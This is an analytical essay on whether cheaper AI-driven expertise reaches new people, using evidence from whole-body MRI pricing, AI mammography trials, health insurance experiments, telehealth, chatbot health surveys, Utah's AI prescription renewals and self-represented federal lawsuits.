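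Software isn't always cheap either. Medicare pays $887 for a computer analysis that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from an existing CT scan, and only $34 of that is for the doctor's interpretation.

### Ezra's cheaper whole-body scan

AI can also reduce the time a patient spends in the machine. Ezra, a New York company, sells whole-body MRI scans to people without symptoms. It buys scanner time in bulk from imaging centres, according to Not Boring's *Ezra*, a 2023 article that the company sponsored. A faster scan normally produces a noisier image. Ezra's AI removes much of the noise, which the company says allows shorter and therefore cheaper scans.

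In May 2025 Function Health, which sells yearly packages of lab tests, bought Ezra and announced the largest price cut so far. Fierce Healthcare's *Function Health acquires Ezra to combine lab testing and AI-powered medical imaging* reports that the companies offered a 22-minute scan for $499 and compared it with an hour-long scan for $1,500.

The AI mainly saved machine time. With ten minutes between patients, a scanner running ten hours a day can serve eight people with hour-long scans or 18 with 22-minute scans. Radiologists, the doctors who specialise in interpreting scans, still read the images, so the customer still pays for their work.

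But shorter machine time can't explain the whole price cut. Fierce Healthcare notes that Ezra's $1,500 scan actually took 30 minutes and, like the new one, left out the spine and lungs. The new scan takes about a quarter less time than that one but costs two thirds less. Ezra's more complete scan cost $2,395 in February 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Imaging startup Ezra hopes to launch 15-minute, $500 whole-body MRI by 2026*.

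The company's other prices also suggest that $499 was unusually low. In Function Health's *Advanced MRI Scans for early detection*, the 22-minute scan cost about $23 a minute, while adding the spine cost another $1,000 for 25 more minutes, or $40 a minute.

The low price has since risen. Function Health's *Function Day* gives the member price in June 2026 as $899, and its *5 reasons people are choosing this 13-organ MRI* lists the same scan at $999 for non-members. The scan still takes 22 minutes, so the increase wasn't due to a longer scan.

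| Date | Ezra scan | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Full body | 60 minutes | $1,950 |
| 2023 | Full body, with AI | 30 minutes | $1,350 |
| Early 2025 | Without spine or lungs | 30 minutes | $1,500 |
| May 2025 | Without spine or lungs | 22 minutes | $499 for members |
| June 2026 | Without spine or lungs | 22 minutes | $899 for members |

The 2026 price is still 40% below the $1,500 that Ezra charged for a similar scan in early 2025. The $499 price may have been an introductory offer, or the company may have found that it could charge more. Either way, a forecast based on $499 scans would have been too optimistic.

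Ezra's founder, Emi Gal, told VatorNews (2024) that he wanted everyone to be getting a yearly scan within three to five years, and that he expected a 10- to 15-minute scan for about $600 within two years.

Prenuvo, Ezra's best-known competitor, also charges far more than that for a whole-body scan. AuntMinnie's *Prenuvo prices new whole-body MRI scan memberships* lists Prenuvo's 2026 prices as $1,199 a year for a more limited scan with lab tests, $2,499 for a whole-body scan with more tests, and nearly $5,000 for a package that adds a brain assessment. Prices could still fall, because the largest scanner makers now sell AI that speeds up scans, and Ezra's rivals can buy it.

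Data on how many people buy these scans are poor. Ezra had completed 1,000 by 2021 and more than 5,000 by 2023, but these figures predate the price cut, so they can't show how buyers responded to it. Function Health claimed 100,000 members when it bought Ezra, with almost 500,000 more people on a waiting list, but they had signed up for lab tests rather than scans.

If demand rose sharply, a shortage of scanners would soon limit how many people could be scanned. A scanner that serves 18 people a day for 300 days a year can scan 5,400 people. Scanning one million people every year would therefore occupy about 185 scanners full time.

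### What happened when hospitals went digital

Radiologists became much faster at reading scans once before, when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Doctors could open a scan on a screen instead of waiting for someone to find and deliver the film. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a study at Vancouver General Hospital, where radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and by 98% for CT scans within a year of the change.

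Results also reached doctors sooner. The median wait for an X-ray report fell from 76 to 38 hours for patients discharged from emergency departments, and from 84 to 35 hours for admitted patients. Doctors had previously ordered whole-body CT only for exceptional injuries, but faster results made it a common choice. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured patient in the United States rose by 60%. Doctor visits didn't rise as much, so most of the growth came from more imaging at each visit.

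This is the best historical evidence that faster reading leads to more scanning, and it is consistent with demand depending on inconvenience as well as price. But use rose by 60% when the wait halved, which implies an elasticity with respect to waiting time of about 0.7, even if the shorter wait caused all of the growth.

Other changes probably contributed. Scanners became faster and better during the same years, which gave doctors new reasons to use them. American doctors and hospitals usually earn more when they do more scans, while insured patients pay only part of the bill. Fear of lawsuits can also lead doctors to order scans. In a 2026 article on Issue Number One, a journalism site at the City University of New York, the health policy researcher Eric Christensen says a busy emergency doctor may find it easier to send a patient to the scanner than to do a full examination. The same article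 attributes much of the recent growth in imaging to an ageing population, since older people have at least twice as many scans as others. The national figures don't separate these causes. Separating them would require comparing hospitals that went digital early with similar ones that waited.

A 60% rise in the number of scans would increase radiologists' total reading time per insured patient by about a quarter if they read 27% faster, and reduce it by about a fifth if they read 98% faster. These figures are rough because one hospital's gain in speed may not match the whole country's.

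### Why radiologists still sign the report

Works in Progress reports that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4% more than a year earlier, even though the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. It also reports that vacancy rates were the highest ever. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly a third over those ten years, so their real pay grew by only about a tenth.

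The shortage continued into 2026. Issue Number One reports that radiologists can no longer keep up with demand, despite rapid growth in the number of AI products for their field. The United States had 25 such products in 2016 and approved another 253 in 2025. Only about 30% of American radiologists used AI routinely in 2025.

One reason is that checking AI takes time. Andrew Moriarity, who runs a radiology practice in Michigan and considers himself an optimist about AI, told Issue Number One that it adds to his work because he has to verify what it finds. Better systems should need less checking, but radiologists also do more than read scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the rest included meals, teaching and procedures that many radiologists don't perform, so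 the share for a typical image reader is probably higher.

American rules also keep a doctor involved. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes software that assists a doctor from software that works alone. A company selling assistive software must show that it performs as well as products already on the market, and a licensed doctor must still read the scan and sign the report. Software that works alone must also detect images that are too poor or too unusual for it to assess. The FDA requires more of this software because a hidden defect could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices.

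A few products have met that standard. IDx-DR examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, and no doctor has to look at them. It is only for adults who haven't already been diagnosed with such damage, and it refers the patient to a specialist if the photographs aren't clear enough.

Insurance can be as restrictive as regulation. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers are reluctant to cover software that works alone. Works in Progress quotes a standard contract under which "no indemnity is afforded for diagnoses generated autonomously by software". The maker of IDx-DR solved this problem by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors if they used it as instructed. A company selling AI readings of whole-body scans could make the same promise, but at much greater risk, because each reading could miss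 any of hundreds of conditions.

If checking an AI report took a third as long as reading a brain MRI from scratch, and the radiologist charged in proportion, the scan's price at Medicare rates would fall from $195 to about $150. Removing the radiologist entirely would lower it to $128.

### Do healthy people benefit from more scans?

Whole-body MRI finds cancers in some people who feel well. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program* (Kierans, Hentel and colleagues, 2026) summarises three reviews of the evidence. The most recent pooled ten studies of 9,024 people without symptoms, and doctors confirmed cancer in 1.57%. Kierans and colleagues run a paid screening programme at Weill Cornell Medical College in New York, so they too have an interest in the subject, but they are frank about the problems.

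Ezra has reported much higher figures. Not Boring says Ezra's scans detected cancer in 13% of its first 5,000 customers, while Fierce Healthcare later reported the company's claim that 6% of members had identified "potential cancer". These customers may have been at unusually high risk, or the counts may include suspicions that later proved wrong. The pooled rate is a better guide for an average healthy person.

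Radiologists also report other findings, such as a cyst or a worn disc in the spine, in 78% to 97% of people. Guniganti and Kierans (2026), two of the Weill Cornell researchers, stress in *Reply to Letter to the Editor* that only 10 to 25% are clinically significant or need follow-up. On those figures, about 6 to 16 people need follow-up for every cancer found.

In two cases that Kierans and colleagues describe, follow-up turned out very differently. One patient's scan showed a 2.1-centimetre growth in a kidney. The patient put off further tests, but a scan a year later showed that it had grown to 3.6 centimetres, and surgeons removed the growth, which was cancerous. A 38-year-old's scan showed what looked like a mass in the stomach. After a CT scan, a camera examination and a biopsy, it turned out to be harmless pancreatic tissue in the wrong place.

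False alarms are so common partly because few of the people scanned have cancer. Suppose a scan detects 90% of cancers and wrongly raises concern in 16% of people without cancer, the average false-positive rate in one of the earlier reviews. If 16 people in 1,000 have cancer, the scan will find about 14 of them and wrongly alarm 157 others, so one alarm in 12 is real. If 75 in 1,000 have cancer, almost one alarm in three is real. Whole-body MRI is already an accepted test for people with certain inherited risks, and studies have found cancer in 5 to 10% of them.

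Gal argued in his VatorNews interview that people accept mammography, the X-ray screening test for breast cancer, even though it also has a false-positive rate of about 11%. But doctors accept it because randomized trials found that it reduced deaths from the disease. No study has shown that whole-body MRI helps healthy people live longer, and the American College of Radiology said in 2023 that there wasn't enough evidence to recommend it for them.

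Finding more cancers doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, because some cancers would never have caused harm. Doctors call finding such a cancer overdiagnosis. In South Korea, ultrasound screening of healthy people in the early 2000s led to a 15-fold rise in thyroid cancer diagnoses, but deaths from the disease did not fall, and many people had surgery they didn't need.

Three employees of Prenuvo's medical group, Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides (2025), defend whole-body scanning in *Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI*, a letter to the journal that published the pooled estimate. They object to calling the pooled detection rate of 1.57% "modest". They point out that mammography finds cancer in 0.4 to 0.5% of screenings, and CT screening of heavy smokers finds lung cancer in 0.8 to 1.1%. The rate in Prenuvo's own study was 2.2%. Doctors caught 64% of those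 cancers before they had spread, and 68% were in organs with no routine screening.

Their company sells the scans, but the last point is good, because a test for several neglected cancers could be valuable even if each is rare. The comparison of detection rates is less persuasive, because a scan of many organs should find more cancers than a test of one, and the rate includes any cancers that didn't need treatment. A first scan can also find cancers that have developed over many years, so a second scan a year later will probably find fewer. The letter itself calls for better evidence on outcomes and costs.

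Unlike a single scan, yearly scans let radiologists see what has changed. This should prevent some false alarms, although nobody has yet measured how many in whole-body screening. The best interval between scans is also unknown.

A cheap scan can raise costs for the health system. In a German study, 2,969 of 5,019 people had a whole-body MRI, and one scan in ten led to further tests. Over two years, outpatient care costs averaged €2,839 for people who had the scan and €2,547 for those who didn't. Even people whose scans showed nothing to report had higher costs than those who weren't scanned. The scan may have made people see doctors more often, or people who agreed to it may already have been more inclined to seek care. American customers usually pay for the scan themselves, while their insurers pay for most of the follow-up, so buyers have less reason to consider the full cost.

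Kierans and colleagues estimated how many people must benefit from earlier detection to justify these costs. They assumed that a scan costs $1,000 and leads to $300 of follow-up, that society will pay $100,000 for a year of life in full health, and that catching a cancer at an earlier stage adds 3.83 such years. On those assumptions, about one in 300 people scanned must have a cancer caught early enough to gain those years. At the pooled detection rate, that is about 22% of the cancers found. If free reading cut the scan's price by 31%, the necessary share would fall to about 16%.

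Nobody knows whether the true share is above or below either figure. The 3.83 years come from a study of blood tests for cancer. Kierans and colleagues think that number probably overstates the gain from MRI, which tends to find larger tumours. The value of yearly scans for healthy people therefore depends much more on what happens to the patients than on the cost of reading the images.

### Breast screening with AI

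The evidence is much better when doctors look for one disease in a group that is already routinely screened. An early attempt to add computers to mammography shows why good trials matter. The FDA approved software that marked suspicious areas in 1998, and Medicare began to pay radiologists $7 extra for using it. By 2010, radiologists used it for about 74% of American mammograms. But Works in Progress describes a study of 43 clinics in which those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

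A Swedish trial called MASAI tested modern AI much more rigorously. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in the national breast screening programme to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that software gave each mammogram in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, and that one radiologist read those with scores up to 9 while two read those that scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

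This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, and screening detected 29% more cancers without more false positives. The extra cancers could have been overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. If the extra cancers would have caused harm, finding them at screening should lead to fewer interval cancers.

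*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), published in January, reports the trial's final results. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or roughly 82 cancers against 93. That difference could easily be chance. The trial is therefore strong evidence that AI-supported screening is no worse on this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers. AusDoc also reports 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types. The trial didn't measure whether fewer women died.

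MASAI used AI to do the same screening with less human work. It didn't increase the number of women screened, because the programme invited them in the usual way. The saved time could allow more screening where a shortage of radiologists limits it. If reading each mammogram takes 44% less work, the same radiologists can cover almost 80% more women, provided there are enough machines and technicians. Jessie Gommers, the study's lead author, suggests in AJMC that radiologists could instead spend the time on other clinical work, which might shorten waiting times for patients.

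Whole-body MRI could also become more useful if doctors offered it selectively. Guniganti and Kierans accept that there isn't enough evidence to scan everyone, but think it may be cost-effective for people whose family history, genes or blood tests suggest a higher risk. A larger share of the alarms would then be real, but there would be far fewer scans than if every adult had one each year.

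## Does cheaper medical advice reach people who would have gone without?

Medical advice doesn't require a scanner, so cheap expertise could lower its price much further than the price of an MRI. Two American studies examined how people respond when a doctor's visit gets cheaper. People were chosen at random to pay less, so the researchers could separate the effect of price from the effect of being ill.

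### When seeing a doctor became free

Between 1974 and 1981, the research institute RAND insured more than 5,800 people from about 2,000 households in six parts of the United States. It randomly assigned families to insurance plans. Some paid nothing for their care, while others paid 25, 50 or 95% of each bill until they reached a yearly limit of at most $1,000. People who expect to be ill tend to choose better coverage, so without random assignment, generous insurance would seem to cause more doctor visits than it does.

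Manning, Newhouse and colleagues (1987), in *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care*, reported the results:

| Share of the bill the family paid | Visits per person per year | People who had any medical care that year |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.55 | 87% |
| 25% | 3.33 | 79% |
| 50% | 3.03 | 77% |
| 95% | 2.73 | 68% |

Lower prices clearly brought care to people who would otherwise have gone without it. People with free care made two thirds more visits than people on the 95% plan, and most of the difference in spending came from whether people sought care at all. Price mattered most to the poor. In the lowest third of incomes, about 38% of people on the 95% plan went a year without care, against 17% on the free plan. In the highest third, the figures were 26% and 10%.

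The RAND researchers estimated the price elasticity at about 0.2. An ordinary percentage change can't be calculated from a price of zero, so they divided each change by the average of the old and new values. For visits, the rise from 2.73 to 4.55 is 50% of the average, and the fall in price from 95% to zero is 200% of the average. Dividing 50% by 200% gives an elasticity of 0.25.

With a constant elasticity of 0.2, a tenfold fall in price would raise use by 58%. In *The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, Three Decades Later*, Aron-Dine, Einav and Finkelstein (2013) warn against relying on that figure, which they say people treat as one of the "universal constants like π". Other simple calculations from the same data gave elasticities between 0.04 and 0.6, which imply that the same price fall could raise use by as little as 10% or as much as quadruple it. The comparison between plans is also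 imperfect, because 37% of the people offered the 95% coinsurance plan refused it or left early, compared with 12% for free care.

For a forecast about AI, the measured rise of two thirds is more useful than the elasticity, but it isn't an upper limit. A free visit in 1975 still took a trip and a wait, and few people would give up a morning to ask whether two cold medicines are safe together. Families on the 95% plan also got free care once they reached their yearly limit, so the experiment didn't measure how people behave when they pay full price all year.

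The extra care generally did little for people's health. Brook, Keeler and colleagues (2006) report in *The Health Insurance Experiment* that paying part of the bill led people to cut highly effective and less effective care about equally, in general without harming their health. But among people who were both poor and sick, those who had to pay controlled their high blood pressure less well, which raised their yearly risk of death by about 10%, according to a Health Affairs article quoted by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance.

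### The Oregon lottery

In 2008 Oregon had room for a limited number of additional adults in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and held a lottery among those on a waiting list. Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues (2011), in *The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, found that winning made people about 25 percentage points more likely to have insurance. The differences between winners and losers therefore reflected only about a quarter of the effect of being insured, so the researchers multiplied them by about four to estimate the full effect.

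According to NBER's *Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, coverage raised office visits by about 50%, from an average of 5.5 a year to 8.2, and doubled mammograms. Emergency department visits also rose by about 40%, with no sign that office visits were replacing them, so easier access to one kind of care seems to have led people to use more of both.

Coverage reduced the rate of depression from 30% to about 21% and nearly eliminated catastrophic medical bills. The researchers detected no change in blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar. The blood sugar result means little, because the improvement they expected from the extra diabetes medication was too small for the study to detect. But the blood pressure result rules out an average fall of more than about 3 points in the upper reading.

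In both experiments, making ordinary visits free or nearly free increased them by half to two thirds. A tenfold increase in how often people seek medical advice would therefore have to come mostly from convenience, or from questions that nobody would take to a doctor.

### Doctors by phone and video

The closest precedent for the convenience of AI medical advice is telehealth, in which companies connect patients with a doctor by phone or video. Ashwood, Mehrotra and colleagues (2017), in *Direct-To-Consumer Telehealth May Increase Access To Care But Does Not Decrease Spending*, examined insurance claims from more than 300,000 patients between 2011 and 2013. They estimated that 12% of telehealth visits for acute respiratory illness replaced a visit to another provider, and 88% were visits patients would not otherwise have made. Yearly spending on these illnesses rose by $45 per telehealth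 user.

Insurance claims don't record what patients would have done without telehealth, so the researchers inferred it by comparing how visits to other providers changed among people who used telehealth and people who didn't. Users' other visits fell by only about 12 for every 100 telehealth visits. They would have fallen by 100 if every telehealth visit had replaced another visit.

This is the best evidence that easier access leads people to seek medical advice they would otherwise have gone without, but it covers a narrow case. Acute respiratory illnesses include colds and sore throats, which often get better without treatment, and a worried person may want to ask about one even when a doctor can do little. The patients were also already insured. A similar study of chest pain or diabetes, or of uninsured people, could give a very different split.

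The University of Michigan Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Virtual "urgent care" may lead to higher rates of downstream follow-up care* describes a later study that compared about 28,700 telehealth visits with 57,400 in-person visits for the same kind of illness between 2016 and 2019. Within a week, 10.3% of the telehealth patients had another visit, compared with 5.9% of those first seen in person.

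Cheap AI advice would save a health system money only if the visits it replaces cost more than the AI consultations and any follow-up visits they lead to. Suppose an ordinary visit costs $150, and 100 AI consultations replace 12 such visits, the same rate as in the Ashwood study. That saves $1,800, so the health system comes out ahead if each consultation costs less than $18. But if ten of the consultations also lead to a $150 follow-up visit, only $300 of the saving is left, and the break-even price falls to $3. An AI consultation could well cost less than that, but with 12 follow-up visits instead of ten, there would be no saving even if the AI were free.

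### Who asks a chatbot

Many people already use AI for medical advice. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, and that a quarter of its more than 800 million regular users do so each week.

Three surveys asked Americans why they use AI for health questions. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) presents a Gallup poll. *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) presents a poll by KFF, a health policy organisation. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) presents a survey for the Pew Research Center.

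| Survey | Adults who use AI for health | How many of these users mention cost |
|---|---|---|
| West Health, late 2025 | 25% have done so | 27% didn't want to pay for a visit and 14% couldn't (users in the past 30 days) |
| KFF, early 2026 | 32% in the past year | 19% say being unable to afford care was a major reason |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, June 2026 | 34% ever do so | About 65% use it to get information at little or no cost |

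The last column varies so much mainly because the questions differ. Many people who could afford a doctor still like free information, so the narrower questions measure unmet need better. By KFF's figures, about 6% of American adults turned to AI in the past year largely because they couldn't afford to see a professional. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, 32% gave that reason, and 25% said they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment.

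However, Kikuchi and colleagues found that 48% of upper-income adults use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Most users of a free service may therefore have other ways to get medical advice, even if the service also helps many people who don't.

For most users, AI adds to a doctor's care. West Health found that 84% of recent users still saw a provider, and more than half used AI for research before or after a visit. But 14% said that AI's advice had led them to skip a visit they would otherwise have made. This figure can't be compared directly with the 12% in the telehealth study, because the 14% is a share of people over 30 days and the 12% is a share of visits. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions in a month and skips one appointment counts towards the 14%, although only one of those questions replaced a visit.

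KFF also found that 42% of people who asked AI about their physical health, and 58% of those who asked about their mental health, didn't follow up with a professional. Many of them would never have gone to a doctor with that question anyway, but others may have missed care they needed.

None of these surveys can show whether chatbots increase or reduce doctor visits overall. People find it hard to say what they would have done without AI, and a chatbot's advice may lead some people to skip a visit and others to make one. Researchers could get a better answer by comparing medical claims before and after people start using a chatbot, as Ashwood and colleagues did for telehealth. Some people also now ask a chatbot about symptoms they would have typed into a search engine. They get a more personal answer, which may be an improvement but isn't a new market.

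### Prescriptions without an appointment

A chatbot's advice is of limited use if the patient still needs a doctor to act on it. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is an exception. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in medical decisions about renewals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a Stanford paper, explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the developer, Doctronic.

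ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot in Utah works. The patient confirms their identity online and answers a chatbot's questions about their medicines and medical history. The system checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, then either sends the renewal to a local pharmacy or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time.

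A renewal costs only $4, according to techdatorom, a secondhand source. But in July 2026 doctors were still reviewing every order, and $4 may not cover their time, so the company may not be able to sustain that price without automating the review.

The state has released five months of results. Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, reports that reviewing doctors agreed with the system in 91% of cases at first and in 97% after a second review. In the remaining cases, the patient lost some time if the system declined a renewal that a doctor would have approved, but might have been harmed if it approved one that a doctor would have refused. Yesil adds that even perfect agreement wouldn't prove the renewals safe, because a routine appointment can reveal a change in the patient's health that nobody was looking for.

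A related worry is that the AI may renew prescriptions without seeing the patient's records from an ordinary clinic. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to those records for renewals. Kathleen Li, the Michigan study's first author, points out that telehealth doctors often lack them too. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board had already asked the state in March to stop the pilot because of the risk of side effects and drug interactions.

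Even if the renewals prove safe, they are unlikely to reach people who have never seen a doctor, because a licensed professional must already have prescribed the drug. They could still help a patient who would otherwise run out of blood pressure pills while waiting for an appointment, but the agreement rates don't show how many patients are in that position. First prescriptions could reach more new patients. Yesil reports that other companies in Utah's programme are moving into refills for chronic disease and first prescriptions for acne.

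### Right answers and healthier patients

AI now does very well on tests of diagnostic skill. In a study Microsoft published in Science in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. On a set of very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials.

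A person at home with a stomach ache can't order a blood test and may not know which symptoms matter. For *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name a possible condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Some participants used a chatbot, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

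| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the scenario directly | 95% | 56% |
| People using the same chatbots | Under 35% | Under 45% |

People who used chatbots did no better than the control group, which represents what people do without a doctor. Many left out important details when they described the case to the chatbot, and others didn't act on a correct suggestion.

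The result is weaker evidence about chatbots in December 2026, because the trial used models from 2024 and newer ones are more capable and can ask better follow-up questions. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness, and real patients know more about their own symptoms and have more reason to persist. But the gap between 95% and 35% was so large that a high score on a diagnostic test doesn't show how well ordinary people will do with the same system.

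A correct answer also has to change what happens to the patient. In the Oregon study, insurance increased diabetes diagnoses and the use of diabetes medicine but had no detectable effect on blood sugar. Users' ratings can't show whether chatbot advice improves health, because most users have no way to check the information. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 47% of people who use chatbots for health consider the information extremely or very helpful and only 5% consider it unhelpful. In the West Health survey, 11% of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

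Whether a chatbot helps also depends on what the person would have done without it. Suppose people choose the right level of care 45% of the time on their own, 60% with a chatbot and 80% with a doctor. Using the chatbot makes someone who can't afford a visit 15 percentage points more likely to choose correctly, but makes someone who skips a visit because of it 20 points less likely to. In the West Health survey, 14% of recent users said they couldn't pay for a visit and 14% said they had skipped one. The two groups may overlap, but if they were separate, the losses in this example would slightly outweigh the gains. A chatbot that recognised when to send people to a doctor could reduce those losses without reducing the gains for people who can't afford a visit.

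## Has AI brought legal help to people who had none?

In the United States, more people began to sue without a lawyer once AI could draft the papers. Researchers can tell because courts record every lawsuit and whether each side had a lawyer, whereas nobody records the medical questions people don't ask. It is harder to tell how much suing on their own has helped these people, and lawsuits are only a small part of what people need legal help with.

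### How large is the gap?

The most quoted measure of unmet legal need comes from the Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money to offices that give poor Americans free legal help. *The 2022 Justice Gap Study* (2022), its report, says that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the civil (non-criminal) legal problems that substantially affect their lives.

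The 92% figure comes from a late 2021 survey of more than 5,000 adults and covers the 2,003 respondents with household incomes at or below 125% of the federal poverty line. Interviewers asked about 81 kinds of problem, many involving housing, health care, benefits or consumer disputes.

The Legal Services Corporation's *Seeking and Receiving Legal Help* explains the calculation. Out of every 100 substantial problems, people sought legal help for 25, and they got less help than they needed for 16 or 17 of those. The other 75 also count as unmet because nobody sought legal help for them, and they make up more than four fifths of the unmet total. They would include, for example, a serious dispute with a landlord that a tenant settled herself.

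Requests to legal aid offices are better evidence of demand. The Legal Services Corporation estimates from a four-week count that people bring these offices 1.9 million eligible problems a year, and that the offices turn away 49% of them, or about 930,000, for lack of resources. These people wanted help enough to ask for it, but because the service is free, their requests don't show how much they would pay.

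### Why people don't ask a lawyer

The sociologist Rebecca Sandefur surveyed 668 randomly chosen adults of all incomes in one Midwestern city to study why so many people never seek legal help (*Accessing Justice in the Contemporary USA*, 2014). Her interviewers described situations that civil law covers, such as a disputed bill or an eviction, without calling them legal. Two thirds of the adults had been in at least one such situation in the previous 18 months, but they regarded only 9% of the situations as legal. They saw 56% as bad luck, part of life or God's plan.

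When people sought advice from no one beyond family and friends, cost was a factor in only 17% of cases. In 46% they saw no need for advice, and in 24% they thought it would make no difference.

Cost matters more in the Legal Services Corporation's survey of low-income people, where 46% of those who went without legal help for at least one problem mentioned it. But that figure counts people rather than problems, so it includes someone with ten problems who worried about the cost of help with one of them. The same respondents thought a lawyer couldn't help with 44% of their problems, and weren't sure about another 30%.

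A comparison by income also suggests that price isn't the main obstacle. People with incomes at least four times the poverty line sought legal help for 32% of their substantial problems, compared with 25% for low-income people. The two groups may have had different kinds of problems, but if price kept most people away, the difference should be much larger.

People can therefore need legal help that they wouldn't buy even at a low price. A tenant who regards an unlawful eviction as bad luck may be willing to pay almost nothing for a lawyer's advice, however much it would be worth to her. Cheaper lawyers won't reach her, but a chatbot might, because she may ask it to help her write to the landlord and find out that she has a legal defence.

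Sandefur's results are consistent with this. People used or considered using a lawyer for 39% of the situations they regarded as legal matters and 14% of the others, although some may have regarded a situation as a legal matter only because a lawyer had told them it was. The American Bar Foundation's *State of the Art in Civil Legal Needs Surveys* (2025) recommends that surveys also measure people's own confidence and skills, and the help they get from family and community. Those measures would show how many of the problems in the 92% need a lawyer.

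### More people are suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those filed by prisoners. They matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, which record each filing, order and hearing. For almost two decades, about 11% of cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share was 11.4% in the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, then rose to 14.5% the next year and 16.8% the year after.

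| | Before AI | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-represented cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 |
| Self-represented share of cases | about 11% | 16.8% |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, self-represented cases | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Docket entries in the first 180 days, other cases | 18.2 | 22.5 |

Nearly all the growth came from people bringing lawsuits. The number of self-represented plaintiffs roughly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly.

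The growth was also concentrated in kinds of case that people had often brought without a lawyer, such as civil rights and employment discrimination. Courts publish standard complaint forms for many of these, and writing the complaint is a large part of the work. The self-represented share barely changed in patent, insurance and product liability cases, which need expert witnesses or long exchanges of evidence. One would expect this pattern if AI had made drafting easier but had helped little with the rest of a lawsuit.

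Some of these plaintiffs may have given up a lawyer they would otherwise have hired. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that between fiscal 2019 and fiscal 2025, self-represented cases in 89 federal districts rose by 62% while represented cases fell by 3%. That is about 15,800 more self-represented cases and 6,300 fewer represented ones. If all 6,300 had become self-represented cases, they would account for about 40% of the increase. This suggests that most of the additional plaintiffs would not have sued with a lawyer, assuming that represented cases would otherwise have stayed level.

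In Vermont, a new kind of legal service seems to have appeared within two years. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the new plaintiffs were immigrants who wanted a judge to order the government to decide their delayed applications. They shared guides online, one of which recommended drafting the papers with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot and then paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review them, less than half the $405 federal filing fee. The guides also told applicants which court to choose, and Vermont's was fast, so AI wasn't the only cause of the increase.

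### What happens to the cases

Shah and Levy looked at the outcomes of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Judges dismissed about 60% before AI and 63% afterwards. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Because there were so many more cases, the number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. The records don't show what the plaintiffs received, but people usually settle only if they get something.

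Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* (2026) is less encouraging. "Pro se" is the courts' term for representing oneself. In 2.8 million federal filings, the share from self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% afterwards. Cohen-Sasson also examined 12,842 of these plaintiffs' complaints in two large categories, civil rights and "other statutory", using a scoring system that flagged unusually even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and many of the words that AI tends to overuse. Among complaints not written on standard forms, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points after ChatGPT's release.

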